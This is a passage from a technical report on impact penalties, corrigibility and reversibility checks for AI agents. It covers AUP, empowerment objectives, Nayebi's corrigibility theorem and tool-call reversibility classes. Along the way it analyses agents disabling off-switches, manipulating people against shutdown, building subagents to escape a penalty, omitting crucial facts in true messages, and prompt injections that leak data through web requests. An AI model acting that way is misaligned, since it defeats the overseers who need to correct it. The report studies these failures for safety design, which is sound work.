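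|---|---|---|---|
| AUP | Penalty | Penalty | Penalty |
| AUP, losses only | No penalty | Penalty | No penalty |
| AUP without the absolute value, as written | Penalty | Reward | Penalty |
| Average attainable value | Reward | Penalty | Reward |

Turner wouldn't call a sufficiently capable AUP agent *corrigible*, which roughly means willing to let people correct it. On AXRP, he said that some versions of AUP help a lot, in some settings, with keeping the agent easy to switch off. But an agent might manipulate people into not wanting to switch it off, and AUP discourages this only where manipulation is a way of gaining power.

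In 2018 he considered a scheme in which the baseline was for the agent to press a button asking engineers to inspect its plan, then do nothing for a month or two. If the engineers disliked the plan, they would shut the agent down, so its attainable values under the baseline would be very low, and going ahead with the plan would count as a large gain. By 2021 he was more pessimistic about using AUP for anything so ambitious.

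### Can uncertainty about goals justify the charge?

The argument in this part is original to this report and starts from Kreps's condition that a menu is never worse than any smaller menu it contains.

Suppose an agent can end up in situation A or situation B. It collects the same reward on the way to either, whatever the true objective is. From B it can do everything it could do from A, and something more besides. Then for every possible objective $R$,

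$$V_R(B) \ge V_R(A),$$

because the agent can ignore the extra option if it isn't useful. Averaging over objectives can't reverse this inequality, whatever their probabilities. Taking the worst case over a set of objectives can't reverse it either. So an agent that worries only about having the wrong goal never has a reason to prefer A, whether it is optimistic or pessimistic. AUP prefers A whenever the extra option improves an auxiliary goal. A charge on gains therefore can't express uncertainty about goals alone.

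The robot may still have a reason not to take the key. People might forbid taking it, but then the routes to A and B would no longer earn the same reward under every objective. That would be a reason to penalise the act of taking the key, even if the key opened nothing.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, proves a similar result for any agent that maximises expected utility in a finite decision tree. If one choice leaves open every probability distribution over outcomes that another does, and some others too, the best expected utility available after the first choice is at least as high. Survival is one example because, with some idealisation, an agent that survives can do nothing and get whatever it would have got if someone had destroyed it. Survival is therefore at least as good for its goals as destruction, and usually better for at least some of them.

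An agent that values its options for their own sake therefore has a reason to disable its off-switch. Tarsney also shows that if a choice opens new possibilities without closing any, the agent will accept some risk of a bad outcome to get them. But he thinks such choices are rare, since most actions close some possibilities while opening others. In those cases some beliefs about the objective will favour the agent with fewer options, and the argument from Kreps's condition doesn't apply.

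What justifies charging for gains is a second concern, which is that people should stay able to correct the agent. In the delayed-specification game, correction arrives whatever the agent does. Suppose instead that it succeeds with probability $c(s)$ if the agent is in state $s$. If $\bar W(s)$ is what the true objective gets on average from an agent that nobody corrects, the future is worth

$$c(s)\,\bar V(s) + \big(1 - c(s)\big)\,\bar W(s).$$

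A new option raises $\bar V$, but it may also lower $c$. In the room, suppose the robot is certain to be corrected after the careful route, while the key lets it shut itself in the locked room. If an uncorrected robot achieves nothing that people want, the key route is worth $1 + c$ and the careful route is worth about 1.47, so taking the key is better only if the chance of correction is above 47%. If an uncorrected robot would do damage worth −10, the chance of correction has to be above 95%.

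AUP's penalty is a crude substitute for working out $c$. It subtracts the same 1/3 from the key route whether the key opens a hiding place or a broom cupboard. It can also miss interference with correction. Suppose people plan to rewrite the agent's reward function and leave the agent running. If the agent stops them, its attainable values might not change, because AUP calculates each value as if the agent were going to pursue the corresponding auxiliary goal, whatever its actual reward. Shutdown is a special case because an agent that is off can't pursue any goal.

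An agent that was uncertain about its objective would have its own reason to preserve people's ability to correct it, because it would expect to do better after learning the true objective. An AUP agent lacks this reason. It maximises the proxy reward minus a penalty, and that total doesn't fall if nobody ever tells it that the proxy was wrong.

Whether gains are dangerous also depends on the surroundings. Turner suggested on AXRP that when the main worry is that an agent will break things, a policy of maximising power could replace inaction as the baseline. That policy would go around the crate in the crate environment, but it would accumulate resources in the real world, so he wouldn't use it there. For very capable agents, he thought designers might penalise large increases in the agent's ability to achieve its main goal, but not ordinary work such as making widgets. He doubted there was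 a clean way to do this.

### The agent's options and the person's

Daniel Filan asked Turner on AXRP why AUP measures the robot's abilities. When a robot breaks a vase, the loss that matters seems to be the owner's, because the owner can no longer put the vase on the table. Turner said a big part of the answer is that the robot's abilities are easier to measure, since it is hard to specify everything a person might do.

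He also gave a reason to expect the two to be related. If people can correct the robot and the robot can still do the right thing, there is a limit to how much they can lose, because they can have the robot do it for them. This assumes that people value what the robot can achieve as much as achieving it themselves, which isn't always true. His counterexample was a robot that can drink more coffee per minute than its owner. He agreed with Filan that AUP is useful only if people have some ability to correct the agent, because otherwise the agent keeps doing a modest version of the wrong thing indefinitely.

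The limit can also fail when a robot and a person need the same thing and nobody can correct the robot in time. In an invented example, a medicine cupboard has a single key, which hangs on a hook beside it. A robot has used the key and can either hang it back up, for a proxy reward of 0.8, or take it to its charging station, for a proxy reward of 1. Nobody can reach the robot until morning, but a person needs the medicine tonight. The robot's two auxiliary goals are that the cupboard is open and that the key is on its hook, and there is no discounting.

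| What the robot does | Proxy reward | Robot could open the cupboard | Robot could put the key on the hook | Person can get the medicine tonight | AUP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hangs up the key | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Keeps the key | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If the robot had done nothing from the beginning, both of its attainable values would also be 1. It receives no penalty for keeping the key, so it keeps it at every $\lambda$. Adding more auxiliary goals doesn't help unless having the key changes what the robot itself can do.

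Penalising gains doesn't protect the person in this contest, but it does in some others. Suppose the person is about to take the key away for good. If the robot does nothing, it will be unable to open the cupboard, so grabbing the key first raises its attainable value for opening the cupboard from 0 to 1. AUP penalises that gain, while a penalty on losses alone doesn't. AUP can therefore discourage a robot from taking things that people would otherwise have had, as long as the robot would have gone without them if it had done nothing.

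Measuring a single agent's ability also leaves out what its helpers can do. Armstrong argues in *Appendix: how a subagent could get powerful* that an agent can often build a second agent, or *subagent*, without triggering the penalty, and that the subagent can then become very powerful. The subagent has the same reward, including the penalty, but the penalty still refers to the first agent's attainable values. The subagent could therefore collect every key in the building if it helped or hindered the first agent just enough to keep those values steady. One reply is that hindering the first agent is itself a loss, so building a subagent that will do this should incur a large penalty unless the effect is reversible. Another is that a powerful general-purpose helper might affect nearly every auxiliary goal, which would make the penalty for building it too large. Armstrong answers that the first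 agent only has to find some way of building a subagent that leaves its attainable values unchanged, after which the penalty barely restricts the subagent. Penalising gains in the first agent's ability partly addresses this problem, because an obedient helper would make the first agent more capable.

### Counting what other people can do

A more direct solution is to include other people's prospects in the agent's reward. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, assume that the agent acts first and that others act after it has finished. The agent doesn't need to know who they are or what they want. It has a set of possible *value functions*, each of which gives the reward that somebody can expect from a given state onwards, and a probability $P(V)$ for each one. When it reaches a final state $s'$, its reward for that step is

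$$r_{\text{value}}(s,a,s') = \alpha_1\, r_1(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\alpha_2 \sum_V P(V)\,V(s').$$

Before then, the agent receives only the first term. Here $r_1$ is the agent's own reward, and the *caring coefficients* $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ determine how much it cares about itself and about others. In the cupboard example, with $\alpha_1 = 1$, no discounting and one other person, hanging up the key is worth $0.8 + \alpha_2$ and keeping it is worth 1, so the robot hangs up the key if $\alpha_2$ is above 0.2.

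This formula rewards the agent for improving other people's prospects as well as for not damaging them. To discourage damage without encouraging help, Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues replace $V(s')$ with

$$\min\big(V(s'),\, V(s_0)\big),$$

where $s_0$ is the starting state. The agent then gets no credit for making somebody better off than they were at the start. Neither version charges it for doing so. The paper also has versions that look at the worst case across value functions or give each person a separate coefficient.

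In one of the paper's examples, several agents want to play with a doll, and the first one decides where to leave it. An agent that maximises the average moves the doll closer to most of the others. An agent that considers the worst case minimises the distance for whoever is furthest away. An agent using the capped formula leaves the doll where it was, because moving it would make things worse for one of the others.

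Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues tested two agents competing for a single key in a gridworld inspired by Minecraft. Each agent has to collect wood and a hammer, unlock a factory, make a box and leave. In one experiment, the agents act at the same time. The first agent learns its behaviour and receives a share $\alpha_2$ of the second's reward at every step, while the second follows a fixed policy.

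| Value of $\alpha_2$ | What the first agent does | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between 0.011 and 1 | Uses the key, then returns it | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | Lets the second agent use the key first | −33 | −25 | −58 |

Returning the key lowers the first agent's reward by 1 and raises the second agent's by 90, so it is worth doing once $\alpha_2$ exceeds 1/90. Letting the second agent go first lowers the first agent's reward by 8 and raises the second's by 8, so it is worth doing only when $\alpha_2$ is above 1. So a very small amount of concern for the second agent removes nearly all of the harm here. When the agents took turns instead, a high enough $\alpha_2$ made the first agent carry extra materials to the factory for the second.

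The choice of coefficients can also create conflicts between people's interests. In another illustration, the shortest path to an exit crosses a garden, whose owner loses 20 whenever anybody walks through. An agent that cares slightly about the owner goes around. One that cares a lot builds a fence, losing 50 itself and forcing a third agent to take the long way too.

Counting rewards at every step, as in the experiment with simultaneous agents, also covers transient harms. A person's pain lowers the agent's reward while it lasts, even if they fully recover. But this works only if the agent assigns some probability to reward functions that penalise the pain, so the designer again has to supply beliefs about what people mind. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues don't address how to obtain realistic probabilities, and they point out that different people's rewards may be on very different scales.

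Their method can also give an agent a reason never to finish, since it is penalised for other people's poor prospects only when it finishes. They prove that this doesn't happen if there is no discounting, every step has a negative reward and some policy is certain to finish from any state. The assumption that others wait until the agent has finished is reasonable for, say, a household robot that works while the residents are out, but it doesn't hold in most shared spaces.

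### Helping one person at another's expense

Several researchers have tried to increase people's control over what happens instead of guessing what they value. *AvE* (2020) trains assistants to raise a person's control, or empowerment, without inferring the person's goal. Such an assistant can't outperform one that knows the goal, but it doesn't depend on a correct model of how people reveal their goals. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) extends the approach to more complex environments. Its assistants maximise the influence of the person's actions on the states the person tends to seek, rather than on all states.

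Giving one person more control can leave others with less. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a manager's scheduling assistant that keeps booking scarce meeting rooms. This helps the manager but makes it harder for everyone else to arrange their own work.

Yang and colleagues measure a person's *effective empowerment* as the mutual information between the person's actions and the state some steps later, which is roughly how much an observer could learn about that state from the actions. If a bystander chooses at random between two corridors that lead to different rooms, the mutual information is one bit. If an assistant moves a box so that both choices leave the bystander in the same place, the mutual information falls to zero. Yang and colleagues add up the bystander's discounted effective empowerment over time, and say that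 an assistant *disempowers* the bystander if the total is lower than it would be with a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random.

They also prove a condition under which this happens. An assistant sometimes chooses actions that help the user and cost the bystander at least $\delta_B$. Let $\eta$ measure how much more often it does this than the reference assistant, with discounting, and let $\epsilon$ be the most that the bystander can gain from everything else it does. The assistant disempowers the bystander if

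$$\eta\,\delta_B > \epsilon.$$

This comes close to restating the conclusion, because it requires the bystander's losses to exceed any gains. The experiments are more informative about how often disempowerment occurs. In each gridworld, an assistant moves boxes while a user and a bystander try to reach goals that reappear elsewhere once reached. Yang and colleagues found disempowerment in 27% to 96% of randomly generated environments, depending on the condition.

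The rate of disempowerment varied greatly with the assistant's objective, even in the same layouts. More capable assistants didn't always disempower bystanders more, so the right objective may let a more capable assistant help with less harm. Because the definition counts any decrease, however small, the percentages measure how common disempowerment was in the tests, but not how severe. The user and bystander followed fixed policies, whereas people might respond to an assistant that kept getting in their way.

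Yang and colleagues argue that AUP and relative reachability can miss a bystander's loss of control. For example, an assistant might take control of every door in a building and open them on its own schedule. The bystander could still end up in any room, but their choices would no longer decide which. A measure of empowerment can miss losses too, because new options can offset the loss of the one thing a person cared about.

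*Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (2023) proposes that an AI system should evaluate how its actions affect everyone's agency, not just one person's. It also warns that large gains on some goals could appear to justify losing others completely. Similarly, if an agent simply adds up how much each person can do, large gains for some people could appear to justify leaving others unable to do anything.

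Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, design an objective that limits such trade-offs. They let $C_h^g(s)$ be the discounted probability that person $h$ attains goal $g$ from state $s$, given a model of how that person and everyone else would behave. The person's power is

$$I_h(s) = \log_2 \sum_g C_h^g(s)^{\zeta},$$

measured in bits. Someone who can choose among four goals and is sure to attain whichever they choose has 2 bits. The exponent $\zeta$, for which the paper suggests a value of 2, makes reliable abilities count for more than unreliable ones. The robot then combines everyone's power at that moment as

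$$P(s) = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h(s)},$$

where a positive $\xi$ gives more weight to people with little power. Finally, it considers how $P$ will develop over time and tends to choose actions that keep it high.

For example, suppose a user and a bystander have 2 bits of power each and $\xi = 1$. An assistant could raise the user to 4 bits while reducing the bystander to 1. Total power would rise from 4 bits to 5, but $P$ would fall from 1 to about 0.83, so the assistant should leave things as they are. With this $\xi$, if two people start equal and one loses a bit or more, no gain for the other can make up for it.

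This objective also treats the robot's own gains differently from AUP. The robot can take a key if that lets people achieve more, and it has a reason to put the key back if somebody else needs it. Heitzig and Potham argue that the robot would also have incentives to follow orders, accept correction and avoid irreversible changes, because these tend to preserve people's power. They support this with proofs and simplified situations, and leave experiments to a companion paper.

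The robot doesn't need to know anyone's actual goals, but the objective has to treat all the goals on its list alike. If a person can get any one of 1,000 documents and the robot shreds the one they wanted, their power falls by only about 0.0014 bits.

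## What does a design that uses both hedges look like?

A robot that gives every goal the same weight has almost no reason to spare the one document its owner wanted. It needs some evidence about which goals matter, and one easily available source is how people have left their surroundings.

### Learning from how people left the room

Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, turn this idea into an algorithm. They describe each state by features $f(s)$, such as the number of broken vases. They assume that a person called Alice acted for some time before the robot arrived, and that her reward was $\theta \cdot f(s)$ for some weights $\theta$. Alice chooses better actions more often than worse ones, but she makes mistakes. The robot didn't see her act. It sees only $s_0$, the state in which she left the room, so it adds up the probabilities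 of all the pasts that could have led there:

$$p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\text{pasts ending in } s_0} p(\text{past} \mid \theta).$$

It then looks for the weights that best explain $s_0$, given a prior, and adds the resulting reward to the proxy reward.

A simplified case with invented numbers shows how the inference works. Suppose that people have crossed a room eight times, that one in three convenient routes goes through a vase, and that the vase is still whole. If nobody minded breaking it, the chance of this would be $(2/3)^8$, or about 3.9%. If people minded a lot, it would be close to 100%. A robot that began with a 10% probability that breaking the vase is forbidden should now raise it to

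$$\frac{0.1}{0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.039} \approx 0.74.$$

This posterior could supply the weights for auxiliary goals of the form "this never happened", where each weight is cost times probability. With a cost of 10, the weight for the vase rises from 1 to 7.4. The weight for injuries stays at 1, because a healed injury may leave no trace in the room. The weight for the key rises only if people had some reason to take it but left it alone.

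Shah and colleagues tested their method in small gridworlds. The table compares a robot that follows only the proxy reward, one that also has a relative reachability penalty, and one that adds the inferred preferences.

| Environment | Proxy reward only | Relative reachability | Inferred preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vase on the direct path | Breaks the vase | Avoids it | Avoids it |
| Toy train running on a track | Breaks the train | Avoids it | Avoids it |
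| Apple trees and a basket, with no task given | No reason to harvest | Doesn't harvest | Harvests apples |
| Train that needs a battery, which the proxy doesn't mention | Lets the train stop | Lets the train stop | Supplies the battery |
| Vase that Alice had no reason to pass | Breaks the vase | Avoids it | Breaks the vase |

In the battery environment, Alice started with two batteries, and the robot finds one battery and a running train. It infers that she was willing to use up a battery to keep the train going. Relative reachability penalises using the battery because nothing replaces it. The robot also wrongly infers that Alice dislikes having batteries around. That error did no harm here, but it could in a house with a drawer full of spares.

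The last row shows the opposite weakness. None of Alice's sensible routes went near the vase, so its survival wasn't evidence of whether she cared about it, and the robot gave it a weight of almost zero. When the robot was unsure where Alice had started, it considered pasts in which she could have broken the vase, so it avoided the vase. But some things survive whatever people do, such as Shah and colleagues' example of oxygen in the atmosphere. People need oxygen but haven't had to arrange for it, so the method wouldn't infer that they want it.

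A robot could cover both the battery and the neglected vase by keeping its uncertainty instead of settling on one set of weights. Suppose it draws samples $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_n$ from the posterior and treats each as a possible true objective. It can then estimate both terms of the exact solution to the delayed-specification game:

$$\bar R(s) \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \theta_i \cdot f(s), \qquad \bar V(s) \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} V_{\theta_i}(s).$$

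Suppose the robot assigns equal probability to people wanting the neglected vase whole or broken. It will earn 1 if the vase ends up as they want and −1 if it doesn't. The average reward is zero either way, so a robot that considers only average reward has no reason to avoid breaking the vase. But if the vase is still whole when people correct the robot, the robot can satisfy either wish and earn 1, whereas if the vase is already broken, the robot earns 0 on average. Average attainable value therefore gives it a reason to walk around the vase, even with no evidence about what Alice wanted.

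Shah and colleagues describe an algorithm that draws such samples, but they used only the samples' mean, which keeps $\bar R$ and loses $\bar V$. They found this version slower and noisier than their main one and didn't pursue it. They suggest that the full distribution could help a robot plan cautiously or decide what to ask Alice.

The method also needs hand-written features, a model of how the environment works and an estimate of how long Alice has been there. When the estimate was too long, the robot still learned what to avoid, but Alice seemed uninterested in apples because she could have picked many more by then. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaced the hand-written features and the known model with learned ones. Given a single state, its algorithm could reproduce a specific skill in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. This makes the approach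 more practical, though copying a skill is easier than finding out which side effects people mind.

The two rewards conflict even when the posterior is good, because the inferred reward usually favours leaving things as they are, while the proxy reward favours some change. Shah and colleagues add the two with a weight they have to tune, much as designers tune $\lambda$.

### Ranking the task last

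A robot can't use the traces people leave to answer questions that never came up before it arrived. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) combines a form of AUP with a requirement to ask first.

The design starts from a one-round game in which neither the agent nor the person sees the full state of the world. The agent can send a message and then has three choices. It can bypass the off-switch and act, propose an action and wait for a reply, or switch itself off. If it waits, the person either approves the action or switches the agent off. The agent maximises

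$$\alpha_1 U_1 + \alpha_2 U_2 + \alpha_3 U_3 + \alpha_4 U_4 + \alpha_5 U_5, \qquad \alpha_1 > \alpha_2 > \dots > \alpha_5 > 0.$$

- $U_1$ is deference: 1 for waiting, and −1 for acting without approval or switching itself off.
- $U_2$ is access to the off-switch: minus any change in the estimated probability that the switch works.
- $U_3$ is truthfulness: 1 if everything the agent says is true, and −1 otherwise.
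- $U_4$ is low impact: minus the belief-based AUP penalty.
- $U_5$ is the task, with a utility between $-B$ and $B$.

This is still a single weighted sum, but the weights are far enough apart to act like a ranking. A lie, for example, lowers $U_3$ by 2. By lying, the agent could gain at most $\alpha_4$ through lower impact and $2B\alpha_5$ through the task. Lying therefore always lowers the sum if $\alpha_3 > \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha_4 + B\alpha_5$, which is one of the theorem's conditions.

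The belief-based penalty is

$$\text{BeliefAUP} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \big|\, \bar u_i(b') - \bar u_i(b) \,\big|.$$

$b$ is the agent's belief about the state before it acts, and $b'$ is its belief after the action and the person's reply. Each $u_i$ is an auxiliary utility between 0 and 1, such as whether the off-switch works, and $\bar u_i(b)$ is its expected value under $b$. Unlike ordinary AUP, the formula evaluates states directly, so it measures lost options only if the designer chooses utilities that describe what is still possible. It can also fail to penalize changes that don't affect the expected values. If the agent thinks a door is equally likely to be locked or unlocked and flips the lock without looking, the probability that the door is unlocked stays at 50%, and the penalty is zero.

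Nayebi proves that an agent maximising the full sum always waits for approval, leaves the off-switch as it was, never lies and incurs no belief-AUP penalty. Within these limits it pursues the task. The proof takes any policy that sometimes acts without approval and replaces those actions with waiting. Each replacement gains at least

$$2\alpha_1 - 2\alpha_3 - \alpha_4 - 2B\alpha_5,$$

which is positive under the conditions on the weights. The whole gain comes from deference. Access to the off-switch then follows because waiting never disables the switch, and truthfulness needs its own term. The low-impact term only rules out high-impact choices among policies that already wait and tell the truth.

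Without the first three terms, the robot in the room has no reason to ask before taking the harmful route. The injury is temporary and need not change any auxiliary utility, so the robot gets the full task reward if it goes without asking. If it asks, it gets the same reward when the person agrees and less when the person refuses. Lying about the route doesn't reduce its reward either. The design ranks deference first, so a person who knows about the injury can say no. It therefore relies on the person to judge what is forbidden.

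However, the person has to know what they are approving. Nayebi recognises that a true message can leave out something crucial, and relies on the low-impact term to cover such omissions. That term can cover an omission about a broken vase, but not one about an injury that heals. Once the higher-ranked terms are satisfied, the agent picks the true message with the highest expected task utility. If that utility is a proxy that omits injuries, a robot scores higher by asking "May I cross on the left?" than by mentioning that someone is standing there. If the person agrees and somebody gets hurt, the robot has still met every condition in the theorem.

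The proof also assumes that a waiting agent can always find a message that leads to no impact. But making an omelette requires breaking eggs, even when people have approved it. Unless the auxiliary utilities ignore changes that the task needs, the agent may have a reason to word its requests so that people reject them.

Obedience alone doesn't make the agent useful. Nayebi constructs a case in which the action is worth −2, shutdown is worth −1, and the person approves everything, so the agent follows all the rules and the result is still bad. To show that people are no worse off in one round, Nayebi also assumes that the person switches the agent off whenever the action looks worse than shutdown, and that shutdown itself has a non-negative expected value.

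In one round, small errors in the learned utilities or the agent's planning cause at most a proportionally small chance of failure. Over many rounds, the conditions for this guarantee become much harder to meet. Raising the weights is enough only if the discount factor is below 1/2, and in some cases below 1/3, whereas the AUP gridworlds used 0.996. At 1/3, a reward three steps away counts for less than 4% of its value. Nayebi suggests clipping rewards when the discount factor is above these limits. Clipping alone doesn't solve the problem, because clipping every round's reward to the same range also shrinks the gain from behaving safely in the current round.

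Two of the results for many rounds are weaker than they sound. The game can include a meter between 0 and 1 that rises as people lose control. If the agent has broken no rules, the chance that the meter ever exceeds a level $\lambda$ in $T$ rounds is at most $e^{-\lambda^2/(2T)}$. (This $\lambda$ is not a penalty weight.) With $\lambda = 0.9$ and $T = 100$, the bound is 99.6%, which rules out almost nothing. The guarantee that people benefit requires an expected task utility of at least $B$, the maximum, in every round.

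### Reversibility for agents that use software

Language-model agents edit files, query databases and send messages by calling software tools. Nobody can compute how well such an agent could pursue thirty auxiliary goals after each email it sends. Overman and Bayati used reviewers' scores instead of attainable values, and kept the rate of violations in their tests close to a target the user set. A simpler approach is to check before each call whether somebody could undo it.

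Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort tool calls into five classes.

| Class | What recovery would take | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because the call changes nothing outside the agent | Act without asking |
| R1, restorable | Writing back a recorded earlier state | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further action at a limited cost | Ask, or use an approved budget |
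| R3, hard to recover | Help from a person or an outside process, or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing would be enough | Never act without approval |

A call counts as R1 only if a full record of the earlier state exists, the agent already has permission to write it back, and nobody outside has seen the change or acted on it. Each tool starts in the class that fits its broadest effect. Written rules can then lower the class for particular arguments, such as a request for a preview of an edit. A call that the system doesn't recognise counts as R4. The working version differs slightly from the table. It requests approval for R2 to R4 and leaves R0 and R1 to the agent's existing permissions.

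Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, give each call a score instead. A person writes down in advance how each tool's effects could be undone and how confident they are in that, as a number $w$. The program works backwards through the agent's proposed calls and looks for a way to reverse each one:

- An exact inverse scores $w$.
- A change that the same tool can reverse under some condition scores $w$ if the condition holds, and 0 otherwise.
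- A partial remedy scores $w$ times one minus the loss, such as a cancellation fee.
- A call that uses up something irreplaceable, or has an effect outside the system, scores 0.

A plan gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and POLAR blocks any plan that scores below 0.80. For example, a remedy with a confidence of 0.95 and a loss of 0.1 scores 0.855 and passes. If the same plan also sends an email, it scores 0.

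Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six language models on simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. POLAR improved the average task reward, which ranges from 0 to 1, in eight of the 18 combinations of model and business. On the airline tasks, the four weaker models gained between 0.11 and 0.18, while the two stronger ones lost 0.07 and 0.12. On the shop tasks, five of the six models did worse, by up to 0.24.

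The airline gains may have little to do with reversibility. In a separate experiment with one of the weaker models, Kang and colleagues allowed only calls with an exact inverse. None of the airline's tools has one, so this version blocked nearly every change. Its reward still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system, so a weak model may improve simply by doing less. Task reward also doesn't measure harm, and nobody labelled the 1,745 blocked decisions as harmful or harmless.

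Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Some runs contained a prompt injection, an instruction that an attacker hides in material the agent reads. They could identify the action responsible in 29 successful attacks. Their system would have requested approval before all 29 actions, while a simple rule based on whether a tool reads or writes would have caught 18. In 1,209 ordinary runs, their system would have requested approval 1,904 times and the simple rule 1,895 times. Only 119 of the 770 successful ordinary runs would have needed no approval. A replay can't show how people would have answered these requests or what the agent would have done next.

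The classes depend on judgement. One of the two authors reviewed 148 tools with suggestions from an AI system. His ratings matched the existing list for 75 and were higher for 67.

Even an undo that works correctly can erase other people's work. When someone else had edited a file after the agent did, restoring the saved copy erased that person's edits in every test. A more careful merge kept the later edits if they were in separate paragraphs from the agent's, and left the file unchanged if they overlapped. The starting-state baseline has the same problem, since returning to an earlier state also reverses changes that other people made and wanted. Recovery also depended on details such as the browser. Reopening a closed tab restored unsaved text from a plain text box in the tested versions of Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari.

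### Disclosure and other prohibitions

Waghmare and Sufi put any intended delivery of content to outsiders in R4, even if the agent can delete the message afterwards, because no later action makes people forget what they have read. A company that keeps backups can lower the class of other calls, but not of a disclosure. The rule doesn't cover incidental notifications, so if editing a document automatically alerts somebody, the call keeps the class of the edit. They acknowledge that this boundary needs clearer guidance.

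Secrets can also leak through tools that seem only to read, for example if an agent puts private data in the address of a web page it requests. Their system tracks the session, and once the agent has read any data, every call that could send data out becomes R4 unless all the destinations are on an approved list. All 11 of the additional attacks it caught depended on treating web requests this way. Without this treatment, it caught 18, the same number as the simple rule. POLAR doesn't score read-only tools, so it has no equivalent protection.

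POLAR gives a score of 0 to outgoing messages, deliveries and transfers to human staff. AUP could easily miss a leaked secret, because the agent may still be able to do everything it could do before the leak. POLAR catches outgoing messages because its designers listed them as irreversible, but it doesn't distinguish a leaked medical record from a receipt the customer requested. Giving transfers to staff a 0 is especially awkward, because a strict gate then blocks the agent from handing a difficult case to a person.

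Both schemes can allow a forbidden action if it is reversible. Suppose an agent reads a colleague's private diary, changes nothing and sends nothing. The call is R0, so the suggested policy lets the agent make it without asking, and POLAR lets it through as well. In the airline tests, changing the number of bags on a reservation counts as reversible, so an agent could pass the check while adding a bag that the customer had refused. Waghmare and Sufi say they don't offer reversibility as a replacement for permission or for judging how serious a harm is, and Kang and colleagues note that their score doesn't measure whether the user authorised an action.

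The classes handle transient harm somewhat better than AUP does. If they applied to the robot in the room, the hurtful route would probably be R3, because a person's recovery is an outside process that the robot can't carry out. The robot would then have to ask before taking that route. But the key route would probably also be R3, since that class includes physical changes, so the person would have to tell the serious request from the trivial one.

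The shop results show the reverse problem, where people want an irreversible action. POLAR most often blocked calls to return or exchange delivered goods, which are ordinary customer requests. Kang and colleagues also built a version that asks the customer for consent instead of refusing. They withhold its comparative results because their archived figures conflict, so it is unclear whether asking would have recovered the lost reward.
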